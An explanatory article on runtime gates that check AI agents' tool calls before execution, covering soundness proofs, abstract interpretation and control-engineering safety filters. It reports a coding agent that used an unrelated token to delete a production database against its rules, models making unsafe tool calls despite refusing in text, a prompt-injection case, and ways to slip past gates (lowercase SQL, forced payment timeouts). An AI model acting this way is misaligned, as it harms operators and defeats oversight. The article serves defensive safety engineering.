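# Pre-action checks for AI agents: when a runtime gate can soundly block unsafe actions

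## What is a pre-action gate, and what makes one sound?

A pre-action gate is software that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the action runs. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. It acts through tool calls, which are named operations with arguments, such as a payment of a certain amount to a certain recipient, or a command for a server's shell (the text interface for running programs). The gate compares each tool call with a policy, the rule it enforces, then allows the call, blocks it or replaces it with another action.

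Such gates are already in wide use. In August 2026, Anthropic began turning one on by default in its programming agent Claude Code, according to the announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic claims only that its gate lowers risk. A sound gate never lets through an action that breaks the policy, which is a much higher standard. Most work on such guarantees for software agents dates from 2026 and exists only as preprints, though it draws on decades of older theory.

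### The agent loop

Without a gate, an agent runs in a simple cycle. The model reads the task and emits a tool call, the surrounding program executes it, and the result joins the text that the model reads before its next proposal. A gate sits between the proposal and the execution. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines it as a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

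with no language model inside it and no ability to write to the database. On a rejection the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason in the place where the tool's result would have appeared. It can then plan again. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that works the same way, returning refusals to the agent and not to the user, who would otherwise have to do the enforcing. In Claude Code a refusal also comes back as a tool result, and after three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops the model and turns to the human, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

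Where a gate is placed can determine how well it works. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports a test of a rule that no tool call may change a record before a verification step has succeeded. When the rule governed the phases of a workflow, 4.4% of changes still came before verification, compared with 4.3% with no hard rule. When it governed the tool call itself, none of 467 changes came before verification, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

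Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a written refusal does not reliably stop the action. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared written refusals with tool calls across 2,304 prompts and five models. In the worst cases, models made the unsafe tool call for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that models sometimes issued a call to fetch material before declining the request in writing, at a rate of 33.6% across seven models. In a small pilot, training on written refusals carried over to tool calls for only some models.

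A log has a different weakness. It records an action only after the agent has attempted it, which is too late to block it. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach, can block an action in time, but it does not check the action's purpose. If it permits contact with the payment service, it allows a payment of 50,000 euros as well as one of 50 euros. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, makes this argument on behalf of a company that develops a gate, but he treats gates and sandboxes as complementary. He cites NVIDIA's security guidance to show that gates have limits too, because an application-level check cannot track what another program does after an approved command starts it.

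A person who must approve each action is also a gate, and often a poor one. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the routine prompts of a coding session. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

### Why the check comes first

Checking an action before it runs takes time and sometimes stops harmless work, but it is justified because some actions can't be undone. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to the founder's account in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single deletion call to the hosting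 provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent's written rules forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested.

Railway later recovered the data. In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, it also acknowledged that deletions through its API had taken effect immediately, with no way to undo them, while the same deletions in its web dashboard were delayed by 48 hours. The company has since applied the delay to both. Such a delay makes an irreversible action reversible, so reviewing it afterwards is useful again. Many actions cannot be made reversible this way. Ray (2026) assumes this in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a single-author preprint on the theory of gates, in which a gate cannot retract a payment once it has let it through.

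### States, actions and the unsafe set

Consider an office assistant with two tools. It can make payments, up to a total of 1,000 euros a day, and it can run shell commands on a server, where it must never delete the production files. (Ray works with a similar assistant, which sends email and has a daily cap for each recipient.)

A *state* describes everything relevant to the policy at a given moment. For the office assistant, it includes the total paid so far today and the files on the server. The *unsafe set*, U, contains every state the policy forbids the system to enter. Here, those are the states in which today's payments exceed 1,000 euros or the assistant has deleted a production file. The *successor set* of an action a in a state s, Post(s, a), contains every state the action could in fact lead to.

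Often the successor set has a single member. If the assistant has paid out 850 euros and proposes a payment of 100, the new total will be 950. Other actions have several possible outcomes. Suppose the assistant proposes to run a clean-up script that empties whatever folder a settings file names, and suppose that another program may rewrite the settings file at any moment. One member of the successor set is a state in which some temporary files are gone. Another is a state without the production files. The basic test for letting an action through is then

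Post(s, a) ∩ U = ∅

or in words, none of the states that could follow is unsafe. The clean-up script fails this test even if it would almost certainly have emptied the right folder. (Passing it is not always enough, since a state outside U may still leave no way of staying outside.)

Suppose an agent has spent 850 euros of a 1,000-euro cap. A payment of 200 would bring the total to 1,050, which is over the cap. The gate can *block* the payment, so that no money moves, or *replace* it, perhaps with a draft that waits for a manager's signature. A payment of 150 would bring the total to exactly 1,000, which is within the cap, so the gate should *allow* it.

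### Sound and transparent

A gate is *sound* if it never allows an action that breaks the policy, whatever sequence of actions the agent proposes, even if an attacker controls the agent. A gate is *transparent* if it never blocks or alters an action that complies. An unsafe action that the gate allows is a *miss*, and a safe action that it blocks is a *false block*.

Soundness and transparency are each easy to achieve alone. A gate that blocks everything is sound, at least where doing nothing is safe, and a gate that allows everything is transparent. The first gate would prevent the office assistant from overspending by blocking every purchase. Researchers in runtime enforcement, the study of mechanisms that make a running program follow a rule, therefore require both properties. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes this pair as the most widely used definition of enforcement.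 *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) illustrates the need for transparency with an enforcer that silences all traffic except on one port. The enforcer makes a misbehaving system comply, but it also severely restricts a system that was already following the rule.

That literature usually defines transparency over whole runs of a program. The monitor must leave a run unchanged if every action in it complies, but if any action breaks the rule, the definition doesn't limit what the monitor does to the others. A gate could block one payment of 5,000 euros, then refuse every later payment, however small, and still count as transparent. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) points out this gap and adds a condition to close it. The definition used here avoids the problem by applying to each action separately.

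In practice, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Anthropic tested its gate on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real cases and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders calls the first flagged, cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. This gate is neither sound nor transparent, and Anthropic does not present it as either.

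Whether a gate is sound can also depend on small design choices, such as what happens when the gate fails. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the tool call goes ahead if the gate crashes, because the designers didn't want faults in their own code to cause false blocks. The gate is therefore unsound whenever it fails, however good its rules are. Uchibeke's system by default denies the call when the policy service is unavailable, which gives up transparency instead of soundness.

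"Sound" has another meaning in program analysis, where an analysis is sound if it accounts for everything the program can do. There the word describes a prediction rather than a gate's record of decisions. A gate can use such a prediction to make its decisions. Suppose an analysis predicts a set of outcomes R for an action, and R contains all of Post(s, a). If R has no member in U, then neither does Post(s, a), and the gate can safely allow the action. A gate that relies on a sound analysis is therefore sound too, but it will block safe actions when R contains unsafe outcomes that could never occur. If the analysis misses even one real outcome, the gate may allow an unsafe action, such as one that deletes the production files.

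### Two traditions

One of the two origins of the gate is computer security, where monitors watch a program and step in when it is about to break a rule. Ray traces the theory to Fred Schneider's 2000 work on which rules such monitors can enforce, and to 2005 work by Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker on monitors that can also hold back a program's actions and insert them later. The definitions of soundness and transparency above come from this research.

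The other source of the idea is control engineering, where it is called runtime assurance. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016. The student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system, fitted to the jets less than two years earlier, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

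Such a system has a *primary controller*, such as a pilot or a neural network, which doesn't need to be verified, and a simpler mechanism that overrides it when safety requires. The mechanism is meant to keep the state within its safety limits, which roughly corresponds to soundness, and otherwise to stay as close as possible to the primary controller's command, which roughly corresponds to transparency. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a version called the Simplex filter, which predicts the next state and passes the command on unaltered if that state is safe. Otherwise, it sends a backup controller's command.

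The traditions differ most over what a refusal does. Ray's model treats a blocked tool call as having no effect on the outside world, so blocking is always a safe option. But an aircraft in a dive keeps falling even when a gate blocks the pilot's commands, so control engineers insist on a *fallback*, an action or controller they trust to keep the system safe. Software agents sometimes need one too, for instance when they are halfway through a task that is dangerous to leave unfinished.

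### What a gate looks like in software

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source gate that works with 14 agent frameworks. In the opening example, someone asks an agent to summarize customer feedback. One piece of feedback contains a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the model will read, and the model responds with a database query that lists the users and then deletes the audit log. Most agent software would simply pass the query on.

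Aegis patches the libraries an agent uses to call its language model. When a reply contains a tool call, the patched library pauses execution and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server. The server first extracts the text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and flags the call as suspicious if it cuts the extraction short. It then compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as a second command appended to a database query, and finally checks the call against the operator's policies. Aegis blocks calls that violate a policy, holds other high-risk calls for up to five minutes for a person to decide, and lets the rest run.

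In the developers' own tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set they had assembled from known techniques. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them queries with an "or" in their conditions, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The result on attacks is good, but it doesn't prove soundness, because a proof would also have to cover attacks outside the set. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss unfamiliar variants and that it can't control calls made outside the patched libraries.

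A deeper limit is that Aegis examines the text of a call and does not compute its successor set. One sample policy is meant to keep a database read-only by rejecting any query that contains words such as DELETE or DROP. The rule lists these words in capitals, and pattern rules of this type are case-sensitive, but database languages generally accept commands in either case. A lowercase deletion would therefore pass this policy, and only the attack patterns could still catch it.

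The office assistant would have a similar problem. In the simplified code that Yuan and colleagues print, the policy check receives only the tool's name and arguments. It could refuse a single payment of 1,200 euros. But if the assistant made three payments of 400 euros in one day, the check would allow each one, even though the third would break the daily cap.

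## Why must a gate consider every outcome an action could have?

Before an action a runs in a state s, a gate has no direct access to the true successor set, Post(s, a). It therefore applies the safety test to a predicted set, P(s, a), and allows the action only if

P(s, a) ∩ U = ∅

where U is the unsafe set.

### The proof

The prediction is an *over-approximation* if Post(s, a) ⊆ P(s, a) for every state s and action a. It then contains every outcome that can occur, and perhaps some that cannot.

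A gate that relies on such a prediction is sound. Suppose the gate allows an action a in a state s, and the resulting state is s′. By definition s′ belongs to Post(s, a), so it also belongs to P(s, a), which contains no unsafe state. Therefore s′ is not in U.

The result extends to a whole run by induction. If the system starts outside U and only allowed actions change its state, every step begins and ends outside U. The proof uses no probabilities and doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it also covers an agent under an attacker's control. However, Post must be complete. If other programs or people can change the state while an action runs or before the next one, Post must also include the states they could bring about.

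A small omission is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the office assistant's 150-euro payment would bring its total to exactly 1,000 euros, its daily cap, but the bank adds a 2-euro fee that counts towards the cap. A gate that leaves out the fee allows the payment, and the total reaches 1,002 euros.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove a theorem of this kind for agents that revise their own plans as they work. Their gate computes the successor set of a sequence of actions one action at a time, collecting every state that the first action could produce, then every state that the next action could produce from any of those, and so on. It accepts a plan only if no forbidden state appears at any point along any sequence the plan permits. The theorem, which appears in a preprint, rests on eight assumptions,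 including that the gate's table of transitions covers every outcome of the actions it models. Zhu and Wang note that the proof doesn't establish that any particular program meets the assumptions.

### A payment that timed out

In the proof, the gate starts from the true current state, but often it cannot. Ray's formal gate, for example, decides from the history of actions that have taken effect, and sometimes nobody can tell whether an action has taken effect.

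Suppose the office assistant's ledger shows 600 euros spent today. The assistant has also requested a 250-euro payment, but the connection timed out before the payment service replied. The service may never have received the request, or it may have made the payment but failed to confirm it. Today's total is therefore either 600 or 850 euros.

The assistant now proposes a new payment of 200 euros. This would bring the total to 800 or 1,050. Since 1,050 is over the cap, the gate must block the payment, even though it may well have been harmless. A payment of 150 would bring the total to 750 or 1,000. Both are within the cap, so the gate can allow it without finding out what happened to the earlier payment. (If the new payment fails too, the total stays where it was, which cannot break the cap.)

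The general rule replaces the single state s with a set K of candidate states, one of which is the true state. The successor set of K collects the outcomes from every candidate:

Post(K, a) = ⋃ Post(x, a), taken over all x in K

The gate makes a prediction P(K, a) that contains all of Post(K, a), and allows the action only if the prediction contains no member of U. This is sound because s is in K, so Post(s, a) ⊆ Post(K, a) ⊆ P(K, a), and the earlier proof applies.

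After the action runs, the gate can use P(K, a) as the candidate set for its next decision, because the new state must be in it. If a tool's reply rules out some of these states, the gate can drop them. The true state stays among the candidates at every step, so the guarantee holds for the whole run even if the uncertainty never goes away.

The following table shows how different assumptions about the timed-out payment affect the gate's decisions.

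| Totals the gate considers possible | New payment of 150 euros | New payment of 200 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 600 or 850 | 750 or 1,000: allow | 800 or 1,050: block |
| 600 only (the payment failed) | 750: allow | 800: allow, and the cap may break |
| 850 only (the payment went through) | 1,000: allow | 1,050: block |
| anything from 600 to 1,000 | 750 to 1,150: block | 800 to 1,200: block |

The gate that treats the timed-out payment as failed is unsound. Even if timeouts are rare and usually mean failure, an attacker who controls the agent can cause them on purpose. If the agent sends ten payments of 250 euros and closes each connection before the reply arrives, the gate's total stays at 600 euros, while up to 3,100 euros may have left the account.

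The gate in the last row has a coarser record, which shows only that up to 400 euros may be pending. It is sound, so it misses no unsafe payments. But it also blocks safe ones, because it can't rule out that the total is already 1,000 euros and therefore blocks every new payment, even one of a single cent.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), also a preprint, treats the same situation more generally. It proves that, given a set of possible worlds, a sound guard may accept an action only if the action passes its checks in every world consistent with the guard's observations. In the paper's example, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. A check finds her draft ready, she then edits a field, and the old result remains in the text the agent reads. If the guard observes the same thing with or without the edit, a sound guard must refuse to rely on the result in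 both cases.

They also identify the most permissive sound guard, which accepts an action whenever it passes in every matching world. This guard makes no false blocks exactly when the correct decision is the same in all worlds it cannot tell apart. Ferrando (2026) reaches a similar condition in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* for monitors that receive only part of an agent's activity.

### Is it necessary to predict every outcome?

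The proof shows that containing every real outcome is sufficient. Whether it is also necessary depends on whether the policy is fixed in advance.

For one fixed unsafe set U, the gate needs less. It must block whenever an unsafe outcome is possible, and it blocks exactly when its prediction contains an unsafe state. So it is sound if and only if, for every state and action,

Post(s, a) ∩ U ≠ ∅ implies P(s, a) ∩ U ≠ ∅

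If an action could lead to an unsafe state, the gate's prediction must include at least one unsafe state, though not necessarily the same one. The prediction can leave out any or all safe outcomes.

In the third row of the table, for example, the gate always counts a timed-out payment as made, which omits the possibility that the total is still 600. But the omitted total is always the lower one, so the gate never misses a breach of the cap. Only the highest possible total matters, whatever the size of the cap, so the gate can keep predicting this way if the finance department lowers the cap to 900 euros.

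The shortcut fails under other policies. Suppose the 250-euro payment was to renew an online backup service, and the company adds a rule that the assistant must never delete the local backup while the online one is unpaid. If the assistant then proposes to delete the local backup, a gate that counts the payment as made allows the deletion. But if the payment failed, the company is left without a local backup or a paid online one.

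Omitting any real outcome can make a gate allow an unsafe action. Suppose a gate's prediction leaves out a real outcome t, so that t is in Post(s, a) but not in P(s, a), and suppose the policy forbids only t, so that U = {t}. Then P(s, a) contains nothing in U, so the gate allows the action, which may lead to t. A gate is therefore sound for every possible unsafe set only if it predicts every real outcome, meaning Post(s, a) ⊆ P(s, a). The earlier proof shows that this condition is also sufficient.

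The argument depends on the prediction method staying the same when the policy changes. A developer who builds a gate for a single rule can leave out anything irrelevant to that rule. For example, a gate that enforces only a spending cap needn't track files. A company that sells a gate to customers who write their own policies can't do this, because it doesn't know which outcomes they will want to forbid.

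### Why one forecast is not enough

Many proposed gates check only one predicted outcome. They get it by asking a language model what the action will probably do, or by running the action once in an isolated copy of the system. If the copy is faithful, one run produces one member of the true successor set. That single outcome is an *under-approximation* of the set, meaning that it includes only real possibilities but may leave some out.

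An under-approximation, such as a single test run, covers only some of an action's possible outcomes. It can prove the action unsafe, because a run that ends in an unsafe state shows that this outcome is possible, and the gate should then block the action. A run that ends safely proves the action safe only if the action has just one possible outcome and the run started from an exact copy of the current state. Otherwise, the outcomes the run didn't cover may still be unsafe.

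Repeated test runs can still miss a rare outcome. Suppose that in one run out of a thousand, another program changes the clean-up script's settings file to point at the production files. There is about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that none of 100 independent test runs will show the deletion. If the isolated copy doesn't include the other program, no number of test runs will show the deletion.

A model's guess about an action's outcome is weaker evidence than a test run. A correct guess describes one real outcome, but the model may also describe something that could never happen, which wouldn't show whether the action is safe or unsafe.

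*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well seven language models predict risk. The models were given recorded runs from two benchmarks, one of digital workflows and one of household tasks, and had to predict whether the current or a later action would be risky. Because most actions were harmless, a model could miss many of the risky cases and still have fairly high overall accuracy. For example, if 20 actions in 1,000 are unsafe, a model that labels every action safe is 98% accurate but misses all 20. Several models also detected far fewer risks when they had to predict further ahead, though their accuracy barely changed.

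In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's forecast with a real test run of each proposed action in a sandbox. On the digital workflows, with one model as the agent, the score for keeping to the rules was 84.7 out of 100, compared with 85.1 with the model's own forecasts and 76.8 with no forecasts. The test runs gave some protection, but violations still occurred. Zhao and colleagues attribute them to later decisions that undid what the test run had shown to be safe. The result is therefore evidence about whole runs more than about outcomes that a single test missed.

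The same experiment also shows that a safety score alone is weak evidence of good predictions. When the researchers inverted the forecasts, the safety score rose to 90.1, but the task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

Forecasts can still help detect danger. The guard in *DreamGuard* (2026) scored 96.3% on a benchmark's measure of whether a guard steps in before the first hazardous action. That is a good result for a detector, but it doesn't mean the guard is sound.

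Zhu and Wang's gate uses evidence of both kinds. It allows a plan only when an over-approximation contains no forbidden state, and denies a plan outright when the gate has a concrete example of a violation. When the over-approximation contains a forbidden state that may not be reachable, the verdict is "indeterminate", which also blocks the action. Separating the two refusals is useful because a closer analysis might clear an indeterminate plan, but never one with a proven violation.

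### Abstract interpretation

A gate for a real system can rarely list every possible state. A server may hold millions of files, and a payment total may have thousands of possible values. *Abstract interpretation* is a mathematical theory for computing with short summaries instead of full states while still accounting for everything that could happen. Patrick Cousot, who co-wrote the passport paper, developed it with Radhia Cousot. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented it as a unified approach to program analysis methods that had seemed unrelated.

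The rule of signs in arithmetic is a simple case. The product of a negative number and a positive number is always negative, but their sum could have any sign. Someone who knows only the signs must therefore answer "unknown" for the sum, which is less informative than the actual sum but never wrong.

In the theory, each summary is an *abstract value*, here called an abstract state. The *concretisation* map γ takes an abstract state z to the set of real states it stands for. If z is "the total is between 600 and 850 euros", then γ(z) contains every state with a total in that range, including a total of 700, which the timed-out payment could never produce.

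For each action a, the gate also needs an *abstract step* F, a rule that turns the summary before the action into a summary after it. The step is sound if, for every abstract state z,

Post(γ(z), a) ⊆ γ(F(z))

This condition requires that every outcome of the action, from every real state the old summary stands for, be among the states the new summary stands for. If K is γ(z) and P(K, a) is γ(F(z)), this is the same condition as in the proof for a gate with several candidate states. A gate that computes with sound abstract steps is therefore sound if its first summary includes the true state.

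For a payment of 150 euros, the abstract step adds 150 to both ends of the range, so the summary "between 600 and 850" becomes "between 750 and 1,000". The gate allows this payment. For 200 euros, the range becomes 800 to 1,050, and the gate blocks the payment. The gate makes the same decisions as with the exact totals, because checking the cap requires only the top of the range. If a rule depended on the exact total, impossible values inside the range could cause false blocks.

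Many accounts of the theory add a second map, α, which takes a set S of real states to the most precise summary that covers it. The two maps form a *Galois connection*, in which α(S) is at least as precise as z exactly when S ⊆ γ(z). A gate doesn't need α. *A Modular Framework for Stack-Heap and Value Abstractions* (2026) notes that the condition written with γ can establish soundness even when no Galois connection exists.

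When there is one, it also defines the best possible abstract step. This step applies the real action to every state a summary stands for, then summarises the results as precisely as the chosen summaries permit. *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) restates the basic theorem that an abstract step is sound if and only if, for every summary, its result is the same as the best step's or less precise. A more precise result would leave out a state that the action could produce. The theorem is the counterpart of the second necessity result above.

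#### The top element

Most systems of summaries include a *top* element, written ⊤, whose concretisation is the set of all states. Returning ⊤ is always sound, so an analysis can fall back on it whenever it cannot determine what an action does. But when the analysis returns ⊤, the gate must block the action, because the set of all states includes the unsafe ones.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies this to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. If a script builds code as it runs and then executes it, the analysis assigns ⊤ to the script's effects. The operator must then remove the construct or accept that the skill will not qualify for the highest verification level. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) uses the same theory to estimate which resources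 a skill can reach. Its analysis may overstate a skill's access but cannot miss any within its model.

Patrick Cousot explains on his page *Abstract Interpretation* why some false alarms are unavoidable in general. No tool can always finish, never miss a violation and never raise a false alarm for all programs, because the underlying questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly. But he adds that engineers have built sound tools with very few or no false alarms for particular families of programs. So a gate for payments is more likely to avoid false alarms than a gate for arbitrary shell commands.

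### Reducing false blocks without adding misses

A gate that relies on an over-approximation can escape the usual trade-off between false blocks and misses. Suppose P₁ and P₂ both contain every real outcome, and P₂ is the smaller set:

Post(K, a) ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁

If P₁ contains no unsafe state, neither does P₂. So a gate that switches from P₁ to P₂ allows every action it allowed before and may allow more. It remains sound because P₂ still contains all the real outcomes.

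Zhu and Wang prove a version of this for their gate. A plan that passes the check under a coarse analysis also passes under a more precise one, provided both analyses are sound and nothing else has changed. A more precise analysis may clear a plan that was indeterminate, but it can't overturn a denial that rests on a real violation. They limit the result to the check for safe outcomes, since other parts of a policy might respond differently when the analysis changes.

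In the payment example, the company could replace the record "up to 400 euros pending" with the exact amount of the pending payment. The possible totals would then be 600 or 850 euros, instead of anything between 600 and 1,000. The gate could then allow the payment of 150 euros while still blocking the payment of 200.

More information can also justify allowing the larger payment. The gate could query the payment service about the earlier payment. If the service confirms that the earlier payment failed and will not be retried, the only possible total is 600, and the gate can allow the 200 euros. If it confirms that the earlier payment went through, the total is 850, and the gate was right to block the 200 euros. But the reply "no record of this payment" may mean only that the service has not finished processing it. Both totals would then remain possible, and a gate that ruled out 850 would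 be unsound.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares guards that use different amounts of information. An agent proposes a change based on what it read earlier, and the state may have changed since. One guard blocks the proposal if anything in the system has changed. A more selective guard blocks it only if the record the agent read has a new version. The most precise guard rechecks whether the conditions for the change still hold. If someone has edited the record without affecting those conditions, only the most precise guard allows the change. Instead of guessing the current state, the system in this model can also spend resources to gather more evidence before it commits to the change.

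Each query for evidence takes time, and somebody has to decide which queries are worth making. Alglave and Cousot show that this choice can be hard. Given an explicit table of possible worlds, it is NP-complete to decide whether a limited number of observation services is enough for exact decisions, which means that no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

### What if anything could happen?

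This assumes that someone can put a useful limit on an action's outcomes, which may look impossible in an open environment. A shell command can start other programs, a web request can reach a server whose behaviour has recently changed, and an email can prompt its reader to do almost anything. If the successor set includes all these outcomes, it will nearly always contain an unsafe state. A sound gate would then block almost every action, making the agent useless.

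If an action can actually lead to an unsafe outcome, the gate is right to block it, and better analysis cannot change that. Refining a prediction only removes outcomes that could never occur. The remaining option is to change the action or its surroundings so that the true successor set no longer contains the unsafe outcome.

Giving the agent a more specific tool can narrow the action. The clean-up script is dangerous because it reads the folder's name from a settings file after the gate has made its decision. A tool that deletes only from one fixed temporary folder doesn't have this problem. Similarly, a payment service could refuse any payment that would take the day's total above 1,000 euros. The office assistant could then propose a payment of 200 euros despite the earlier timeout, because the total could no longer reach 1,050.

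Another option is to limit what can happen in the environment. The operator could lock the settings file while the clean-up script runs, so that no other program can redirect it. The company could give the assistant a prepaid card with a limit of 1,000 euros a day, which would cap spending even if the gate wrongly allowed a payment. These measures shift some of the trust to the lock or the card's issuer.

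*Look Before You Leap* (2026) supports redesigning the tools in this way and recommends reconsidering the agent's interface when an action offers nothing that a guard can check with little overhead. It also argues that false alarms are tolerable because the agent receives a clear refusal and can try again, wasting only one step. That is reasonable when another route exists, but if every route to the goal passes through an action that the gate must block, a false block makes the whole task fail. The paper's own guards check only whether an action is valid and unambiguous, so a valid command with a harmful effect would still pass.

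The policy can be narrower as well. Zhu and Wang exclude physical consequences that their model doesn't represent, so their theorem covers only the forbidden states that someone has defined. For an email, a gate can usefully guarantee a rule about which addresses may receive which files, but it can't guarantee that no reader will misuse the contents, because it has no model of the reader.

How much useful work an agent can do under these restrictions depends on the job. Paying invoices requires only a small set of well-defined tools, but repairing an unfamiliar server may require commands that nobody anticipated. For such repairs, an operator may have to accept a limit on the probability of harm instead of a guarantee against it. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proposes deriving such a limit from logs of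 the effects of the agent's past actions.

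## Why is it not enough to check the next state?

In some states, the system has not yet broken a rule but can no longer avoid breaking one later. A gate that checks only whether the next state breaks a rule will let the system enter these states, even if the gate predicts every outcome correctly.

Consider a cart rolling towards a wall at 10 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s², its controller sends a new command every half second, and the policy forbids hitting the wall. The controller now asks to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next half second. In that time the cart would cover

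10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 m

and reach 11 m/s. If the wall is 6 m away, a next-state check accepts the request, because the cart would still be 0.75 m short of the wall. But a vehicle at speed v with brakes of strength b needs v²/2b to stop, which here is 11²/10 = 12.1 m, so the cart will crash. The request is safe only if the wall is more than 5.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 m away.

At 6 m the cart was already too close to stop, since stopping from 10 m/s takes 10 m. At 12 m the gate can still stop it in time. If the cart accelerates for half a second, it will have 6.75 m left and need 12.1 m. If it brakes at once, it stops with 2 m to spare. Blocking the request without braking isn't enough, because a cart that coasts for half a second has 7 m left and needs 10 m.

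The proof in the previous section assumed that only allowed actions change the state. That assumption fails for a moving cart, whose state changes even when the gate blocks a command. The gate therefore needs a safe command to send in place of the blocked one, and it must intervene while a safe command still exists.

Uncertainty makes the gate intervene earlier. If the brakes may deliver only 4 m/s², stopping from 11 m/s could take 15.1 m, and the request is safe only if the clear distance ahead is more than about 20.4 m. The gate must use this distance even if the brakes usually perform better.

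### Safe regions

A *safe region* is a set S of states that contains no unsafe state and from which the system never has to leave. For every state s in S, there must be some action a that satisfies

P(s, a) ⊆ S

where P(s, a) is the gate's prediction, an over-approximation of the true successor set. The gate allows an action only if it passes this test. If the system starts in S, every allowed action keeps it there, and the gate always has at least one allowed action to substitute for a refused one.

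For the cart, S contains the states in which the distance to the wall exceeds v²/2b. The gate still predicts only half a second ahead. The region accounts for everything after that, because its designer has worked out which states leave room to stop. (The prediction must also cover the moments between two decisions. For a cart moving straight at a wall, the end of the interval is the worst moment, but a drone could clip a mast and be clear of it again by the next check.)

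Control engineers call such a set *control invariant*. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines it as a set in which every state has a permitted command that keeps the system in the set. Finding one is often the hard part, and the main control methods differ in how they do it.

### Simplex

The *Simplex architecture* is a well-known runtime assurance design that pairs an unverified primary controller with a fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) calls these the *advanced controller* and the *baseline controller*. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, such as robots and aircraft.) A *decision module* monitors the state and switches to the baseline controller if continuing with the advanced one could soon lead to a violation.

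The cart's baseline controller applies full brakes. Every half second, the decision module computes which states the cart could reach under the advanced controller's command. If full braking would still stop the cart in time from all of those states, the module allows the command. Otherwise, the cart brakes.

This rule over-approximates the states that the system could reach before the next decision. Engineers must verify beforehand that the baseline controller keeps the system safe when it starts from any state in a known region, and that the decision module switches before the system leaves that region. They can compute the controller and the decision module directly if the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear. According to Mehmood and colleagues, no direct method exists for nonlinear systems, which has limited the use of Simplex.

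### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood and colleagues remove the need to verify the baseline controller. In their version, the decision module always holds a complete backup plan that it has already checked. Each step runs as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with it.
3. The decision module checks whether the sequence is *permanently safe*, meaning that the system stays within its limits throughout the sequence and for ever afterwards if it keeps repeating the last command. This must hold for every possible disturbance.
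4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
5. The system executes the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest.

Suppose the cart is 20 m from the wall. The sequence "accelerate for half a second, then brake to a halt" needs 17.35 m, so the decision module accepts it. Half a second later, the cart is 14.75 m from the wall at 11 m/s, and its controller outputs another command to accelerate. Accelerating for another half second would take 5.75 m, and stopping from 12 m/s would take a further 14.4 m, so the decision module rejects the new sequence. It continues the stored one, and the cart brakes to a halt 2.65 m from the wall.

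The safety theorem guarantees that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as it starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof is a short induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, only another safe plan can replace it, and the remainder of a safe plan is also safe.

A decision module that rejects every new plan would also satisfy the theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues add a transparency theorem. They prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: its commands always leave a safe way to continue, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every such plan.

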